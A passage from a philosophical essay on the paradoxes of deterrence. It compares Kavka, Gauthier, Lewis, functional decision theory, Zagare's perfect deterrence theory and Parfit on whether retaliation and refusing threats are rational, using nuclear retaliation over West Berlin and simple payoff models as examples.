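Philosophers have concentrated on this last-town case, in which punishment would serve no further purpose. In *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, Kavka (1978) asked what someone should do if only a sincere intention to retaliate could prevent a terrible attack, but retaliating would be a useless slaughter. He rejected, for such cases, what he called the Wrongful Intentions Principle, which holds that it is wrong to intend what it would be wrong to do. He thought it can be right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out, because the intention may prevent the attack without harming anyone. He expressed a similar view in a later chapter, *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*.

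The premise most open to attack is that we should judge an intention by its effects, as we would any other act. Someone who thinks being ready to massacre people is corrupt in itself will reject this premise, and the philosopher Anthony Kenny concluded that forming such an intention is wrong.

It is also unclear whether a rational and decent person could form the intention to retaliate. Kavka illustrated the difficulty in 1983 with his toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the next day that will make her ill for 24 hours. She knows that she will have the money before it is time to drink and will then have no reason to do it, so it is hard to see how she can sincerely intend to. A person who knows that retaliation would be pointless faces the same obstacle. Kavka thought that such a person might first have to corrupt herself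 by becoming someone who would want revenge.

### Gauthier's argument from plans

The philosopher David Gauthier held that if it is rational to adopt a deterrent policy, it is also rational to carry it out. *Threats and Preemptive Practices* (Finkelstein, 1999) traces his attempts to defend this view over the years.

His 1984 test for adopting a policy can be put in simple terms. Let $L$ be what an attack costs the committer and $C$ the further cost of retaliating. Let $p$ be the chance of an attack if she commits to retaliating, and $p'$ the chance if she does not. Committing is better when

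$$p(L+C) < p'L, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad \frac{p'-p}{p'} > \frac{C}{L+C}.$$

The left side of the second inequality is the share of attacks that the commitment prevents. Suppose that retaliating would be 99 times as bad for the Americans as losing Berlin. The commitment is then worth making only if it prevents more than 99% of attacks. If the chance of a Soviet attack would otherwise be 50%, the commitment has to reduce it to less than 0.5%.

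Gauthier then argued that nobody can consistently accept such a policy and reject the acts it requires. He supported this with cases of promising. In one, two farmers, Clarence and Doreen, are about to retire, and each needs help with ploughing. Clarence's field is ready this week and Doreen's next week. She will help him only if she believes that he will help her in return. He would pay someone $10 to force him to keep his word, since he would still come out ahead. He would save the $10 if he resolved to help her and then did so. Gauthier concluded that a rational agent should choose the best plan and then follow it, without working out the benefit of each act separately.

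The argument is weakest where it extends from promises to threats. When Clarence's turn comes, Doreen has already ploughed his field, and he is still glad that he made the agreement. A committer who is attacked, however, has gained nothing from her threat and would have been better off not making it. Gauthier saw this difficulty and argued in 1994 that she could still benefit from a general policy of making and carrying out threats. According to Finkelstein, he later accepted the objection that if the very first threat fails, the policy has brought no benefits yet and may never bring any, so the agent then has no reason to stick to it.

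Finkelstein tries to repair the argument by counting a better chance of avoiding the attack as a benefit in itself. Someone who buys a lottery ticket and loses did still get the chance she paid for. However, the attack has now happened, so the committer has to weigh this benefit against the full cost of retaliating, with no discount for the chance that she would never have to pay it. The formula leaves open where to set the zero point for utility. If zero is the position after an unpunished attack, avoiding the attack is worth $L$, and retaliation is rational only when

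$$(p'-p)L > C.$$

Since $p'-p$ cannot be more than 1, retaliation that does more harm than the attack always fails this test. Nuclear war over Berlin would fail it by a wide margin. The repaired argument therefore supports modest punishments but not nuclear retaliation, the case that made the paradox famous.

Larry Alexander and Warren Quinn made a moral version of Gauthier's inference. They argued that if someone may set up a machine that punishes wrongdoers automatically, he may also punish them by hand. Alexander accepted that on his principles a town could install a machine gun to shoot people who trespass on the courthouse lawn, if it gave them enough warning. A reader who finds this absurd has to deny either that the town may make such a threat or that permission to make a threat includes permission to carry it out.

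### Why Lewis separates the two acts

Lewis (1984), in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, denies that permission to intend retaliation extends to retaliating. He thinks that in a genuine case of the paradox, it is right to form the intention and wrong to carry it out. He sees no contradiction in this, because the judgements are about different acts, though he admits it is sad that the right act might cause the wrong one. Similarly, he judges that officers who protect their country by making themselves ready to massacre civilians are both benefactors and fiends, and he sees no need for an overall verdict on them.

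This works only if a person can form an intention without having a reason to act on it. Lewis considers in a footnote that, to form a real intention, the committer must give herself some desire that will move her when the time comes. Retaliating would then satisfy one of her desires, so Gauthier could say that it was rational. Lewis answers that it would be rational only in a minimal sense, because the new desire does not fit with the rest of what she wants. On this answer, the committer can deter an attack only by making herself partly irrational, as Schelling's householder did with his drug. Finkelstein objects that separating the intention from the reason to act is of little practical use when the committer can neither bluff nor automate her response, since a target who knows that she will not act irrationally will ignore her threat.

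Lewis also thinks that the paradox does not apply to actual American nuclear deterrence. After a large attack, a president would not know how much of the country had survived, how many weapons the enemy had left or what might stop the war. A counterattack might be useless or might even save the country, and he could not know which in advance. Lewis believes that the intention to strike back only if it seemed right would frighten an enemy enough to deter an attack.

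His reasoning fits an attack on the United States better than the seizure of West Berlin. After losing the city, the president would have known that his own country was intact and that launching a nuclear strike would endanger it. He might have hoped that retaliation would win the city back or prevent further conquests, but he would have had far less reason to think it could save his country.

### How functional decision theory defends retaliation

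FDT reaches Gauthier's conclusion without needing a separate argument that the agent should carry out her intention. She selects one output for her decision procedure, and that output is both what the attacker tried to predict and what she does if he attacks. If it is "retaliate", she loses $p(L+C)$ on average, and if it is "do nothing", she loses $p'L$. She retaliates when the first figure is smaller, which is the same condition as Gauthier's in 1984. FDT does not condition on the attack having happened, so the comparison gives the same answer afterwards. She retaliates for the same reason she refuses to pay in Mechanical Blackmail, which is that the policy has the lower expected loss.

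This defence depends on whether the attacker was responding to her decision procedure. If he never considered what she would do, or would have attacked in any case, then $p$ equals $p'$ and FDT gives her no reason to retaliate. Even if he did consider it, he may have misjudged her. Given the Berlin figures above, an FDT agent retaliates only if the policy stops more than 99 in 100 of the attacks she would otherwise suffer. It would be hard to be that confident about a foreign government. FDT therefore supports nuclear retaliation over a city only under demanding assumptions, though it supports punishments that harm the retaliator less under much weaker ones.

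An attack is also some evidence that the policy could not have influenced this attacker. Oddly, an updateless agent ignores this evidence when she decides whether to punish him.

Commitment theory is a recent proposal that reinterprets theories like FDT as accounts of what an agent would have been wise to commit herself to do. It treats this as separate from the question of which act is rational, which it leaves to decision theory. The agent makes one general resolution to act, from now on, in whatever way it would have been good to have committed herself to. If someone then attacks her, she retaliates out of loyalty to her past self, much as a person gets up early because she decided to the night before. Commitment theory recommends the same acts as FDT, but one can accept it without claiming that retaliation is rational at the time or that the agent can influence a prediction made in the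 past.

This view is closer to Lewis's than to Gauthier's because it allows that she may be committing herself to something irrational. Unlike Lewis's, it implies that she should carry out the commitment. Whether people can keep such a resolution when their lives are at stake is a psychological question. The view also offers no further answer to someone who asks, when the time comes to act, why loyalty to her past self should outweigh a nuclear war.

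### Perfect deterrence theory

The political scientist Frank Zagare and the mathematician Marc Kilgour reject the idea that a rational agent could deter anyone by threatening an act she would not want to carry out. Their perfect deterrence theory takes its name from Selten's perfectness test. In *Perfect Deterrence Theory*, Zagare calls a threat "capable" if carrying it out would leave the target worse off than under the status quo, and "credible" if the committer would prefer carrying it out to conceding. This meaning of "credible" is narrower than "believed by the target".

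In the simplest model, a challenger decides whether to attack, and the defender then fights or gives way. If each knows the other's preferences, deterrence fails unless the threat is both capable and credible (Zagare, 2013, *Deterrence Theory, Then and Now*). The idealised Berlin threat was certainly capable, but it was not credible if the Americans would rather have lost the city than fought a nuclear war. In that case, the theory predicts that the Soviets would have taken Berlin.

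A game with one more step shows that the theory is subtler than a rule that only credible threats deter. The challenger makes a demand or leaves things as they are. If he makes a demand, the defender concedes or resists. If she resists, he backs down or goes to war. Zagare ranks the outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with the challenger's ranking first:

| Outcome | Challenger would back down | Challenger would go to war |
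|---|---|---|
| No demand | 3, 4 | 3, 4 |
| Defender concedes | 4, 2 | 4, 2 |
| Challenger backs down | 2, 3 | 1, 3 |
| War | 1, 1 | 2, 1 |

In both versions, the defender would rather concede than go to war, so her threat of war is not credible. If the challenger would back down when resisted, she can safely resist, and he makes no demand because he foresees this. If he would go to war, she concedes, so he makes his demand knowing that she will. Deterrence can therefore succeed without a credible threat of war, but only because she would prefer to resist if he made a demand. Under the theory, she can never rely on an act that she would want to avoid when the time came to carry it out.

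Zagare accuses older deterrence theory of inconsistency. It often treats a nuclear confrontation as a game of Chicken, in which war is the worst outcome for both sides. To explain why neither side attacks, it has to assume that each is rational when it is deterred and irrational when it threatens mutual destruction. The accusation is fair against a theory that assumes CDT. An FDT theorist would answer that her agent applies a single standard throughout, because FDT evaluates policies and the threatened act is part of the best policy. This disagreement is about whether rationality applies to policies or to individual acts, and game theory cannot settle it.

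Their definitions also make the disagreement look larger than it is. Gauthier and Finkelstein reserve the word "threat" for an intention that would leave the agent worse off if carried out. Zagare calls a threat credible when the committer would prefer to carry it out, so Gauthier would not count it as a threat. Nobody in this debate denies that such harms can deter, so the dispute is about harms the committer would prefer not to inflict.

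Zagare, reviewing his own theory, cites evidence that governments behave as it predicts. Vesna Danilovic found that a state's regional interests predicted the success of deterrence better than the coercive tactics that theorists such as Schelling had recommended. Stephen Quackenbush tested the theory's predictions on a large set of relations between states and found general support for them. These findings suggest that real states often doubt threats that would be ruinous to carry out. But governments cannot read one another's decision procedures, so the findings do not show what an agent should do if others could predict her reliably.

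### Punishment and denial

So far the committer has tried to deter attacks by making the attacker suffer for them, which is called *deterrence by punishment*. *Deterrence by denial* discourages an attack by making it unlikely to succeed. A bank uses punishment when it announces that it will pursue robbers no matter what it takes, and denial when it buys a safe that they cannot open.

Suppose that an attacker gains $g$ if he succeeds and loses $c$ if he fails. Let $q$ be his estimate of the chance of success, $H$ the harm that the victim has said she will do to him for attacking, and $r$ his estimate of the chance that she will really do it. An attack is worth making when

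$$qg - (1-q)c - rH > 0.$$

Denial lowers $q$. The safe is already in place, and the bank doesn't have to decide later whether to keep it locked. Punishment works through $rH$, and the dispute between Gauthier, Lewis and Zagare is about whether a rational attacker should think that $r$ is above zero. If he can be sure that $r$ is zero, increasing $H$ makes no difference.

A safe or a wall protects without conditional harm. Soldiers who defend a border harm the attacker only if he attacks, so their defence may be a conditional harm. But they have an immediate reason to shoot, because they may stop him. The credibility problem therefore does not arise as long as fighting does the defender more good than harm. Finkelstein similarly distinguishes harming someone to prevent a wrong from threatening harm to dissuade him from it. Killing a person who is about to kill you is prevention. The old common-law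 rule that let the police shoot a fleeing suspect who ignored a warning relied partly on dissuasion, since killing someone merely to stop him from running away would be excessive.

Denial also has strategic drawbacks. A missile shield protects a country from attack, but it may also protect the country from retaliation and so weaken its rival's deterrent. Quackenbush concluded that an American shield could make deterrence more stable, but Zagare thought it would probably undermine stability in the long run if it antagonised Russia or China.

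Planners did not believe they could defend Berlin, so the Americans could hardly rely on denial. They threatened punishment instead, though they would have had every reason not to carry it out once the city had fallen.

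## Whether one agent can hold both policies

An FDT agent can have good reason both to refuse threats and to punish attacks. But when someone else's commitment targets her, she has to know whether it is an extortionate threat or a deterrence commitment like her own, and she cannot tell which it is from the payoffs.

### Two games with the same payoffs

In both of the following illustrative games, a committer has announced that he will punish the target for defying him. In the deterrence game, the target wants to take something from him. In the extortion game, he demands money from the target. The target's payoffs come first and the committer's second:

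| | Deterrence game | Extortion game |
|---|---|---|
| Target complies | refrains: 0, 0 | pays: −3, 3 |
| Target defies, committer does not punish | takes: 3, −3 | refuses: 0, 0 |
| Target defies, committer punishes | takes: −10, −5 | refuses: −13, −2 |

Adding 3 to each of the target's payoffs in the extortion game and subtracting 3 from each of the committer's turns it into the deterrence game. Paying becomes (0, 0), refusing without punishment becomes (3, −3), and refusing with punishment becomes (−10, −5).

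The shift doesn't change what anyone should do, because the zero of a utility scale is arbitrary and only the gaps between outcomes matter. Let $r$ be the target's estimate of the chance of punishment. In the deterrence game, taking gives the target $3-13r$ and refraining gives 0. In the extortion game, refusing gives $-13r$ and paying gives −3. In both games the target does better by complying if $r$ is above 3/13, or about 23%. The committer's payoffs also have the same gaps in both games. Compliance gives him 3 more than unpunished defiance, and punishing lowers his payoff by 2, so he gains by binding himself to punish if he thinks the chance of compliance is above 40%.

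An agent who looked only at these payoffs would therefore have to treat the two games alike. Adding an earlier move, in which the committer decides whether to bind himself, does not distinguish them. If he doesn't bind himself, the target defies him and goes unpunished, and that outcome is already in the table.

Definitions of "threat" based on payoffs have the same limitation. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) calls an announcement a warning if carrying it out would be worse only for the target, and a threat if it would be worse for both parties. Punishing lowers the committer's payoff by 2 in each game, so both announcements are threats under his definition.

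*Assure and Threaten* (Gauthier 1994) uses a similar definition and gives an example that could fit either game. Two farmers share a lane to the public road. The one who lives further along it decides to stop helping with repairs, because he knows his neighbour needs the lane and will maintain it alone. She threatens to let it fall into disrepair, although she would rather do all the work than lose the lane. The farmers rank the three outcomes in the same order as the players in the table. She can say she is deterring a free rider, and he can say she is extorting labour for repairs she would have made anyway.

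The games differ only in their descriptions. "Takes" implies that the thing belonged to the committer, and "pays" implies that the money belonged to the target. Any criterion for telling deterrents from threats has to use a fact like this from outside the game tree. Possible facts include whether the committer would do the harm anyway, how the target would have fared without the committer, and what a fair share would be, though each still has to be tested. Measuring gains and losses from the status quo does not avoid the problem, because the parties then have to agree on what the status quo is and whether it counts.

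### Exempting one's own commitments

Asking whether the two policies are consistent can mean any of three questions, which have different answers: whether one agent can hold both without contradicting itself, whether two such agents can meet without disaster, and whether deterrence would survive if everyone refused to respond to conditional harms.

An agent can, without contradiction, resolve to ignore other people's conditional harms and to carry out its own. The first policy applies when the agent is the target of a conditional harm and the second when it is the one imposing the condition, and no situation requires it to act in two incompatible ways.

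However, an agent that simply exempts its own commitments gives other people no reason to respect them. If both parties follow this rule, the result depends on what the committer knows before he binds himself:

| | Deterrence game | Extortion game |
|---|---|---|
| Both exempt their own commitments, and the committer has already bound himself | −10, −5 | −13, −2 |
| Both exempt their own commitments, and the committer foresees defiance in time | 3, −3 | 0, 0 |
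| Both classify conditional harms in the same way | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

In the first row, the target defies and the committer punishes. In the second row, the committer sees that a commitment would be useless and does not make one. This prevents disaster but leaves the target free to take what she wants.

The last row describes agents who respect deterrence commitments, refuse extortionate threats and agree about which is which. The target refrains from taking, the committer does not bother to demand money, and nobody carries out a punishment. The two policies were meant to achieve this together, but it requires that both parties classify commitments the same way and know that they do. If Washington and Moscow both accept the rule "respect deterrents and refuse threats" but classify the commitment over Berlin differently, they end up in the first row.

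### Parfit's threat-fulfilling threat-ignorer

Parfit explored a world full of agents who ignore other people's threats but keep their own commitments. He starts with people who cannot deceive one another and who never do what they believe will be worse for themselves, so none of them can credibly threaten to do something that would make them worse off. He then asks what someone would gain by becoming a threat-fulfiller, who always carries out his threats, or a threat-ignorer, who always disregards other people's.

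The first threat-fulfiller gains a great deal, because everyone believes him and gives in. He might make only defensive threats, but he could also demand the largest share of every joint project, or even enslave the others. A threat-ignorer gains only by avoiding such losses, so he can never be better off than he was in the original world.

A disposition to fulfil threats is most useful when nobody ignores threats, and a disposition to ignore them is most useful when everybody else fulfils theirs. Parfit argues that each person would do better to adopt both dispositions, whatever the others do, but that everyone might be worse off if all did so, which resembles a Prisoner's Dilemma. Threats would then be useless, but somebody might still foolishly make one, be refused and carry it out.

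Once everyone is both a threat-fulfiller and a threat-ignorer, a person may do better to stop being a threat-fulfiller, since his threats can no longer achieve anything and he might make one by mistake. He should remain a threat-ignorer, because giving in would be very bad for him in a world of threat-fulfillers. In the end Parfit recommends ignoring threats and keeping promises, so he keeps the policy of refusal but not the commitment to punish.

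This matters most to people who need deterrence for protection. The strong can exploit the weak with warnings alone, because harming the weak may cost them nothing. If the weak had weapons that could destroy both sides, they could defend themselves with credible threats. Parfit suggests that this may be partly why the French general Pierre Gallois welcomed the spread of nuclear weapons. But Parfit adds that the weak would lose this protection if the strong became threat-ignorers. Such threat-ignorers disregard defensive threats too, because the definition of a threat in terms of payoffs does not distinguish defensive threats from others.

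In the actual world people can partly hide their motives, so it would be hard to prove that one had both dispositions. Carrying out a threat proves little when doing so harms the threatener only slightly, because someone who only wanted a reputation for carrying out threats would do the same. Parfit concludes that a genuine threat-fulfiller should welcome infallible lie detectors.

His claim that each person gains by changing depends on the assumption that one person's change does not cause everyone else to make the same change. He says that if it did, nobody would gain from adopting both dispositions. The assumption is reasonable for a large society of ordinary people, but it fits FDT agents badly. FDT agents who use the same decision procedure change together, because each is choosing the output for all of them.

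Suppose that such an agent is equally likely to be the target or the committer, and that committers bind themselves before they meet their targets. If everyone ignores conditional harms and carries out their own, she averages −7.5 in either game. She averages 0 if everyone complies and commits to punishing, or if everyone defies and nobody punishes. She therefore has a good reason to avoid combining universal refusal with universal punishment, but these payoffs do not show which of the two policies she should give up in which game.

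### The island and the coconut

Schelling's drug raised the question of whether it is rational to act on a disposition that was worth acquiring. Parfit also tests this with a story about two people on a desert island who cannot deceive each other. One becomes a threat-fulfiller and has a bomb that could blow up the island. He forces the other to work as his slave by repeatedly threatening to explode it. Killing him would not help, because the bomb goes off unless he regularly dials a secret number.

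The slave then manages to become a threat-ignorer, and comes to believe that ignoring threats is always rational. The master has neglected to threaten that he would disregard such a change, so the slavery ends. But one day the master forgets that the former slave has changed, and threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut that the former slave has just picked. The former slave refuses, and they both die.

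Parfit thinks that it was rational for the man to become a threat-ignorer, because the change was very likely to end the slavery at a small risk, but that it was irrational to refuse the coconut, because the man knew that refusing would kill him and do nobody any good. It was in the man's interest to believe that refusing was rational, but that did not make the belief true.

Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, reports that Gauthier first accepted that the man should refuse and die, declaring "We are unmoved". Gauthier later held that it is rational to act on a disposition only if one still has reason to believe that acquiring it made one's life go better. The man loses that reason when refusing would kill him, so he can rationally hand over the coconut.

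Parfit answers by changing the story. Suppose that being a threat-ignorer had already saved the man's life once. Acquiring the disposition was good for him overall, even if it kills him now, so Gauthier's revised rule again implies that he should refuse. Suppose also that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. If he gives up the coconut, he will soon be free, so he cannot say that he would rather die than return to slavery. It seems absurd for him to die by acting on a disposition just because it was once useful.

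Gauthier could say instead that it is rational to act on a disposition only while having it still makes one's life go better. This gives the right answer about the coconut, but Parfit points out that it would ruin Gauthier's defence of keeping promises. Someone who has already received her benefit, and can break her promise in secret, would do better to stop being trustworthy just long enough to break it. The rule would also undermine the policies of refusing threats and retaliating against attacks, because the disposition to refuse or retaliate often has no further use once the threat or attack has come.

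The man might have adopted a more cautious disposition, to ignore threats except when doing so would be disastrous. According to Parfit, Gauthier replied that any such exception could make the disposition less valuable in advance. This seems right in the slavery case, since the master always threatened disaster, so the exception would have covered every threat.

FDT can deal with the rescue more easily than Gauthier's rules can. An FDT agent chooses a whole policy, so she can respond one way on ordinary days and another way on the day the rescuers land. On ordinary days, refusing protects her from a lifetime of slavery, so she should accept a considerable risk of being blown up. Once the rescuers have landed, refusing would protect only a coconut, so it would be worth doing only if the master were almost certain not to threaten a refuser by mistake in that situation. He has just shown that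 he is forgetful, so an agent who had foreseen this possibility would hand over the coconut. She would still refuse on an ordinary day, and Parfit would call that irrational too.

### Gauthier's limit on disastrous threats

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier considers the agent who commits to a threat. If the farmer's neighbour defies her threat, she can justify letting the lane decay only as part of a general policy of making threats and carrying them out. A firm that always retaliates against rivals who cut their prices may lose money on one occasion and still gain from the policy overall. If the firm does gain overall, retaliating is rational even on the occasion when it loses money.

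The policy does not extend to what Gauthier calls "apocalyptic" threats, which would bring utter disaster on the person who carried them out. If such a threat failed to deter, the agent would lose more by following through than the policy had gained or could be expected to gain, so carrying it out would be irrational. A rational agent would know this beforehand and could not sincerely make the threat. Gauthier admits that he missed this limit when he earlier defended the rationality of nuclear deterrence.

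By this standard, the master on the island could not rationally threaten to explode his bomb, and the idealised American threat over Berlin would also be irrational. The limit depends on how much the committer would lose by carrying out the threat, not on the threat's purpose, so it rules out a ruinous deterrent but permits extortion when the committer would lose little. It makes some disasters less likely but doesn't distinguish deterrence from extortion.

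MacIntosh (2022) summarises Gauthier's 1994 theory as supporting only assurances, such as a promise to help with the harvest, and not threats. The 1994 article is less strict and allows threat policies in some contexts. But Gauthier suggests that these contexts may depend on other people being irrational, because a rational person may respond with a policy of resisting threats. Among fully rational people, he says, threats "might prove altogether irrational". His definition of a threat includes the farmer's attempt to stop her neighbour from free riding, so if all threats were irrational, deterrence would disappear along with extortion.

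### Whether refusal is itself a threat

An agent who announces "I will ignore all threats" may seem to be making a threat. In the extortion game, once the committer has bound himself, paying gives the target −3 and the committer 3, while refusing gives them −13 and −2, so refusing is worse for both. If the target announces beforehand that she will refuse, she is saying, as a committer does, that she will respond to a certain act in a way that harms them both. Parfit allows that a threat-ignorer could be a special case of a threat-fulfiller, someone who has threatened to ignore other people's threats.

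If this is correct, the threat-ignoring policy does not protect a target from a committer who also ignores all threats. He would ignore her announcement that she will refuse, threaten her anyway, and punish her when she refused. The policy protects her only from committers who adjust their behaviour to it. It works best when she alone refuses to adjust, so each side has a reason to commit itself first.

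The objection that refusal is itself a conditional harm overlooks what the person refusing would have done without the threat. A shopkeeper who already meant to stay open today does not introduce a new harm by staying open after a gangster orders him to close. His staying open hurts the gangster only because the gangster has committed himself to burning down the shop, with all the risks of doing so. By contrast, a robber who shoots a traveller for refusing to pay does something he would not have done if she had paid. On this view, refusal is not a conditional harm, so an agent who ignores threats does not have to ignore refusals.

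This answers the objection, but it relies on what the refuser would have done anyway, which is not in the game tree. It is also not enough to defend holding both policies. Soviet leaders who would have taken West Berlin if nobody had threatened them could say that they were only doing what they would have done anyway, and they would be right that taking the city was not a threat. But it would still have been an attack, and by refusing to respond to the American commitment, they would have made deterrence impossible.

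The answer also doesn't cover the responder in the ultimatum game. She accepts $5 but rejects $1, so her choice depends on the offer, and rejecting costs both players money. By the payoff definition she is making a threat, as is anyone who says they will walk away from a deal that would still benefit them. A company that tells its supplier to cut prices by 5% or lose its business is giving a useful warning if it has found someone cheaper, but it is making a threat if it would lose by leaving and only wants a better deal. Anyone defending the ultimatum responder needs an account of fairness that explains why holding out for half is legitimate and holding out for nine tenths is not.

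### What would remain if everyone refused

If everyone ignores every threat, including defensive ones, and everyone knows this, then nobody gains by extortion or by committing to costly punishment. The commitment doesn't deter potential attackers because they act as if it didn't exist.

People could still rely on denial and on *incapacitation*, which means restraining an attacker so that he cannot attack again. Finkelstein's distinction between preventing a wrongful act and dissuading someone from it separates what would still work from what would not. A guard could still stop a man about to kill someone, but a military commander would achieve nothing by threatening disproportionate retaliation, even if he was justified in making the threat.

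The robber in the first test case would give up demanding money, but he could still search the traveller's bags. The bank would still foreclose on an unpaid mortgage, because selling the house recovers its loan. When the bank says it will foreclose, it is giving a warning rather than making a threat in Parfit's sense, and a borrower who ignored the warning would lose the house. The state would still have a reason to imprison thieves who were likely to steal again, but not thieves who had become harmless. The proposer in the ultimatum game would offer $1, even if the responder had said she would reject it. West Berlin would fall, because the Americans could neither defend the city nor disable the Soviet army.

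Protection would also cost more. Suppose a thief gains $500 if a burglary succeeds and loses $100 in time and equipment if it fails. Without punishment, burglary pays as long as more than one attempt in six succeeds. If he also expected punishment to cost him an average of $200 per attempt, it would pay only if more than half of his attempts succeeded. Householders who could not rely on punishment would need locks that stopped five in six burglaries instead of half, and they would have to pay for the locks whether or not a burglar ever came.

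### Whether punishment would work on rational people

Some defenders of the threat-ignoring policy accept much of this and apply it to criminal law. They agree that it makes sense to imprison criminals to stop them from committing more crimes, or to refuse to trade with them. But they claim that more intelligent agents would ignore a punishment that exists only to influence behaviour.

A critic can answer that the state still has a reason to punish such an agent, because other people are watching. And if people benefit from less crime, a more intelligent population should be able to make punishment work at least as well as the present one does. The defenders reply that intelligent citizens would overthrow an unfair government rather than give in to it. That may be true, but it does not show that the same citizens would ignore a fair law against theft.

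The critic's point about onlookers holds only if enough of them respond. In the deterrence game, suppose a share $f$ of potential thieves ignore punishment and the rest respond to it. A state that always punishes loses $5f$ per potential thief on average, because only those who ignore punishment steal. A state that never punishes loses 3, because everyone steals. The state therefore does better to punish if fewer than 60% of potential thieves ignore punishment. In that case, someone who ignores it gets −10 when she could have had 0 by not stealing, much like the rock that a committer nukes to keep its other targets paying. A lone tax refuser is in the same position, because the government loses little by making an example of her. Above 60%, the state stops punishing and thieves get 3 each, so ignoring punishment helps a thief only if most others do it too.

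A population of FDT agents could reach either result, depending on what they want. Suppose each agent is as likely to be a thief as a victim, and a thief gets only 2 from something worth 3 to its owner. If everyone ignored the law and the state gave up punishing theft, each agent would lose half a unit on average. If everyone respected the law, they would lose nothing, so they would choose to respect it. By the same reasoning, if a robber got only 2 from a payment that cost his victim 3, they would all choose to refuse robbers. They would adopt both policies and agree on where each applied.

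This is a better case for punishment than the claim about intelligence, but it proves less than it seems to. If these citizens all reasoned exactly alike, they could decide not to steal and would not need prisons. Punishment becomes useful when some people reason differently or expect to gain from theft more often than they suffer from it, but those people may not accept the bargain. The argument also depends on theft being wasteful. If the usual thief were starving and the usual victim had bread to spare, people who might be in either position could prefer a law that let the thief take it. The Soviet leaders had no prospect of changing places with the West Berliners, so this kind of agreement would have given them no reason to respect the American commitment.

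## Whether the harm would be done anyway

Many defenders of the threat-ignoring policy distinguish threats from other conditional harms by asking whether the committer would do the harm anyway. On this criterion, a conditional harm is a *threat* if the committer would not inflict it if he didn't expect it to influence the target. Otherwise it is a *warning*. A threat-ignoring agent disregards threats but takes warnings into account, as she would bad weather.

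Suppose the target has already defied the committer. Let $k$ be what the committer would lose by inflicting the harm, and $b$ what he would gain by it, leaving out any effect on how people respond to his policy. The harm is a warning if $b > k$ and a threat if $b < k$.

The definition of $b$ has to leave out onlookers as well as the target. A robber may gain from shooting a traveller who refuses, because the next traveller will hear about it. If that gain counted towards $b$, any extortionist with a reputation to protect would be giving a warning, and so would the committer who nukes rocks to keep its other targets paying.

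### The textbook definition

Parfit defines a threat as something that would be worse for both sides if carried out, which is also the usual definition in game theory. Philip Straffin's textbook *Game Theory and Strategy* uses it, and Econlib's encyclopedia entry on game theory notes that carrying out a threat is generally costly. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) writes that someone who makes a threat says he will do "what he would manifestly prefer not to do if the contingency occurred". A landowner who tells a trespasser that he will call the police is giving a warning, because he would want to call them if the man stayed. If he says he will shoot, he is probably making a threat.

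Whether a threat works does not depend on which side would suffer more if it were carried out. Schelling disagreed with the game theorists Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa, who had described threats with the phrase "This will hurt you more than it hurts me". In his example, a man threatens to blow his brains out over a woman's new suit unless she gives him the last slice of toast. She will give it to him if she believes he has arranged things so that he must carry out the threat. The same would be true if he threatened to throw his scrambled eggs at her.

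Schelling also says that a warning helps both sides by preventing a result neither wants, while a threat can leave its target worse off than if it could not have reached them. In *Measure for Measure*, Angelo holds a prisoner whom he has no reason to torture. When the prisoner's sister comes to plead for her brother, Angelo threatens to torture him unless she sleeps with Angelo. She would have done better to stay away, because torture is useful to Angelo only if he has someone to threaten with it.

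The textbook definition and the criterion classify the same cases as threats as long as nobody else is watching and the committer's preferences stay fixed. Neither distinguishes deterrence from extortion. Schelling discusses both as threats, along with society's threats to prosecute crimes.

### Schiller's alternative

Schiller argues in *Is that a threat?* that a speaker who gives a warning informs the hearer about the game she is already playing, while a speaker who makes a threat tries to change the game. In one of his examples, Wedge makes a threat by telling Biggs that she will punch him if he takes the last slice of pizza. If a bystander tells Biggs that Wedge will punch him, it is a warning, because the bystander has no control over the punch.

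The accounts disagree about whether a sadist can make threats. On the textbook definition he can only give warnings, because he would enjoy doing the harm. Schiller instead treats the enjoyment as making a threat credible. For Schiller, whether a statement is a threat depends on which game the two people had accepted before one of them spoke. If everyone ought to know that whoever takes the last slice gets punched, then telling Biggs so is not a threat.

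By this standard, Dulles made a threat when he announced massive retaliation in January 1954, but an official who repeated it years later might only have been reminding the Soviets of something they already took for granted. A gang that had collected protection money for long enough would also only be reminding its victims. The standard may capture how people use the word "threat", but it is a poor guide to what to refuse. A target needs to know whether the racket depends on its victims' compliance, and an old racket can depend on it as much as a new one.

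### The five test cases

The robber in the first case gains nothing by hurting a traveller who has hidden her money, so he is making a threat. But suppose her money is in her coat and he would find it easier to rob her if she were dead. He would then be giving a warning. Refusing would not protect her, because he would shoot anyway. Paying might not protect her either, since he might shoot her afterwards to leave no witnesses. He would need to make a believable promise to spare her.

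The criterion is whether refusing would do any good, not who is in the right. The more ruthless robber is therefore the one whose demand she should take seriously, though this may seem perverse. Setting aside who is in the right is an advantage for a theory meant to serve agents with any goals.

A bank's statement that it will foreclose is a warning if the bank would recover more by selling the house than it would spend on repossessing it. A landlord's eviction notice is also a warning if the landlord would evict the tenant to let the flat to someone who will pay. But if the house would sell for $15,000 and foreclosure would cost $20,000, the bank would foreclose only to keep other borrowers paying, so its statement is a threat.

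Prison passes this test to the extent that it keeps the thief from stealing while he is held, but not to the extent that it only deters him and others. Part of a prison sentence can therefore be a threat even if the rest is not. Suppose that prison costs the state $40,000 a year, and that a thief at large would do $65,000 of damage in the first year and $10,000 less in each year after that. The state would want to hold him for three years even if nobody could be deterred. In the fourth year he would do only $35,000 of damage, less than the cost of holding him, so the last two years of a five-year sentence are a threat. A thief who ignored threats would consider only the first three years when deciding whether to steal.

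Nuclear retaliation over West Berlin fails the test of whether the harm would be done anyway. Schelling's *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956) uses massive retaliation against small encroachments as an example of an act that the committer has no incentive to perform before or after the event. It contrasts this with saying that one will fight if attacked, which is "no more than a communication of one's own incentives".

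Dulles hoped to move American policy in that direction. Schelling quotes an October 1957 article in which Dulles looked forward to the 1960s, when the countries around the Soviet Union and China might be able to defend themselves against a full conventional attack. An aggressor would then have to choose between failing and starting a nuclear war himself. This would have turned much of the American deterrent into a warning, but it would not have helped West Berlin, which nobody thought they could defend.

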